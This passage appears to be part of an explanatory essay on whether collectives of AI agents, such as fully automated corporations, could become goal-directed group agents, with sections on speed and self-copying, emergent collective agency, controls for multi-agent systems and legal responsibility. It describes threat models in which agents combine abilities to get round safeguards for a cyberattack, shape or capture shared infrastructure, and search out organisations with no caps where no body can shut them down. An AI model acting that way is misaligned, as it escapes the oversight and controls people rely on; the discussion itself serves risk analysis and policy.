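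Companies lose information as they grow because people communicate slowly. If each manager can supervise ten people, a company with 10,000 workers needs three layers of managers between them and its head. If each layer passes on 80 per cent of what matters, the head hears 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half of it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee directly and do without most of these layers.

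AI systems can also copy themselves, while a corporation can't copy its best engineer. Each copy keeps the original's memories as well as its design, and copies can share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. They also note that physical experiments and chip factories can't be sped up at will, and that nobody knows how much a group of near-identical copies gains from working together.

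The most important difference may be that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, strike or tell the newspapers, and they need the same air and food as everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect this dependence on people to fade, so the fact that we have survived corporations staffed by people is little evidence that we would survive corporations without them. Even corporations staffed by people were not always gentle. The East India Company governed much of India with its own army until 1858, when the British government took over. The government could do this because it was stronger than the company.

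Whether these systems are agents matters more here than in the previous arguments. If a market has no goals, surviving one is weak evidence that people could survive a superintelligence that does. Firms are a closer comparison because they pursue goals, but they are much more limited than a superintelligence. The points about speed, copying and dependence on people hold even if markets are not agents.

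### Automated corporations as group agents

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, draw on List and Pettit to suggest that AI agents of about human ability could form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and motives different from their members'. This is one of the four possible routes to superintelligence they describe, and they say that researchers poorly understand how such group properties arise.

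The route itself doesn't depend on the collective being an agent. Genewein and colleagues also describe economies of AI agents in which prices coordinate specialists. Such an economy might solve problems that no single agent could, even if the economy as a whole had no goal. But their measure of intelligence is an agent's average performance over all possible tasks, and to give a market a task, someone has to offer a reward for it, as the designers of the auction among language models did. If the collective is not an agent, it could still have the abilities claimed for it, but not the motives.

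One reason Jørgensen and colleagues give for their causal test is a related worry that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. They also mention agents that compete until they exhaust a shared resource, and agents that combine harmless abilities to get round safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Neither harm requires a super-agent, since fishing fleets have depleted fish stocks without forming one, and a single person could direct the cyberattack.

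*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats "emergent collective agency" as a practical hazard and one way AI agents on the open internet might fail. The report links it to two conditions. The agents must last long enough to accumulate information and resources, and they must be able to change the infrastructure that they and other agents rely on, such as public lists of software tools. The agents' message board in the July 2026 incident was a small example of such infrastructure, although one company was running the test.

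Agents appear to be starting to shape this infrastructure. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship in 6 per cent of one common type of tool server in early 2025 and 62 per cent a year later. But they say nobody has yet observed agents shaping or capturing their infrastructure at scale. They use terms such as "planning" and "colluding" to describe patterns of behaviour, not humanlike intentions.

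Their proposed controls would work whether or not the group had become an agent. An organisation can cap how fast its agents act and how much they spend, treat unknown agents and tools as untrustworthy, and limit its agents to infrastructure that checks identities. But these limits could be less reliable against a group with a goal, because it might search for the one organisation that had set no cap. A group without a goal would reach that organisation only by chance or because some member had a reason to. In the open environments that concern Reid and colleagues, no central body has the authority to shut down every agent involved, so such a gap could be hard to close.

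### Who answers for the harm

The verdict seems most likely to matter for responsibility, since blaming something usually presupposes that it could have chosen differently. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that AI systems and well-organised groups can both make choices of their own, for much the same reasons. Fourie cites the philosopher Virginia Held's narrower point that a group with a decision procedure can be held morally responsible, unlike a random collection of people. On that test, an automated corporation with voting rules might be open to blame, but a crowd of agents that happened to join the same attack would not.

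Even when a group has a procedure, observers can blame the wrong part of the group. Grinbaum warns that they may single out a visible leader who was not the main source of what the group did. An agent that hands out many assignments can look like a commander even when a shared belief or a convention that began elsewhere mattered more.

Legal responsibility is more flexible. Fourie separates legal personhood, a status that lets something hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change those rights and duties by acting. A newborn baby is a legal person but can't sign a contract. A legislature could therefore give a group of AI agents legal personhood without first deciding whether the group had goals.

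That doesn't make it a good idea. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that corporate personhood works because courts can trace a corporation's decisions to people, and can look behind the corporation when someone uses it for fraud. A similar shield for AI would make it harder to reach the people responsible. Commerce doesn't need one either, because software already trades and negotiates contracts on people's behalf. The objection holds whether or not the AI group is an agent, because it is mainly about owners escaping liability.

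Courts can also divide responsibility for a harm that no group agent caused. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not show which manufacturer had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from the makers of a substantial share of the drug, with each company paying in proportion to its market share. Under the same rule, a company that had supplied 20 per cent of the agents involved in some harm might pay 20 per cent of the damages, unless it could prove that its agents took no part. The rule would need a reliable record of who deployed each agent, and nobody yet has the authority to require one on the open internet.
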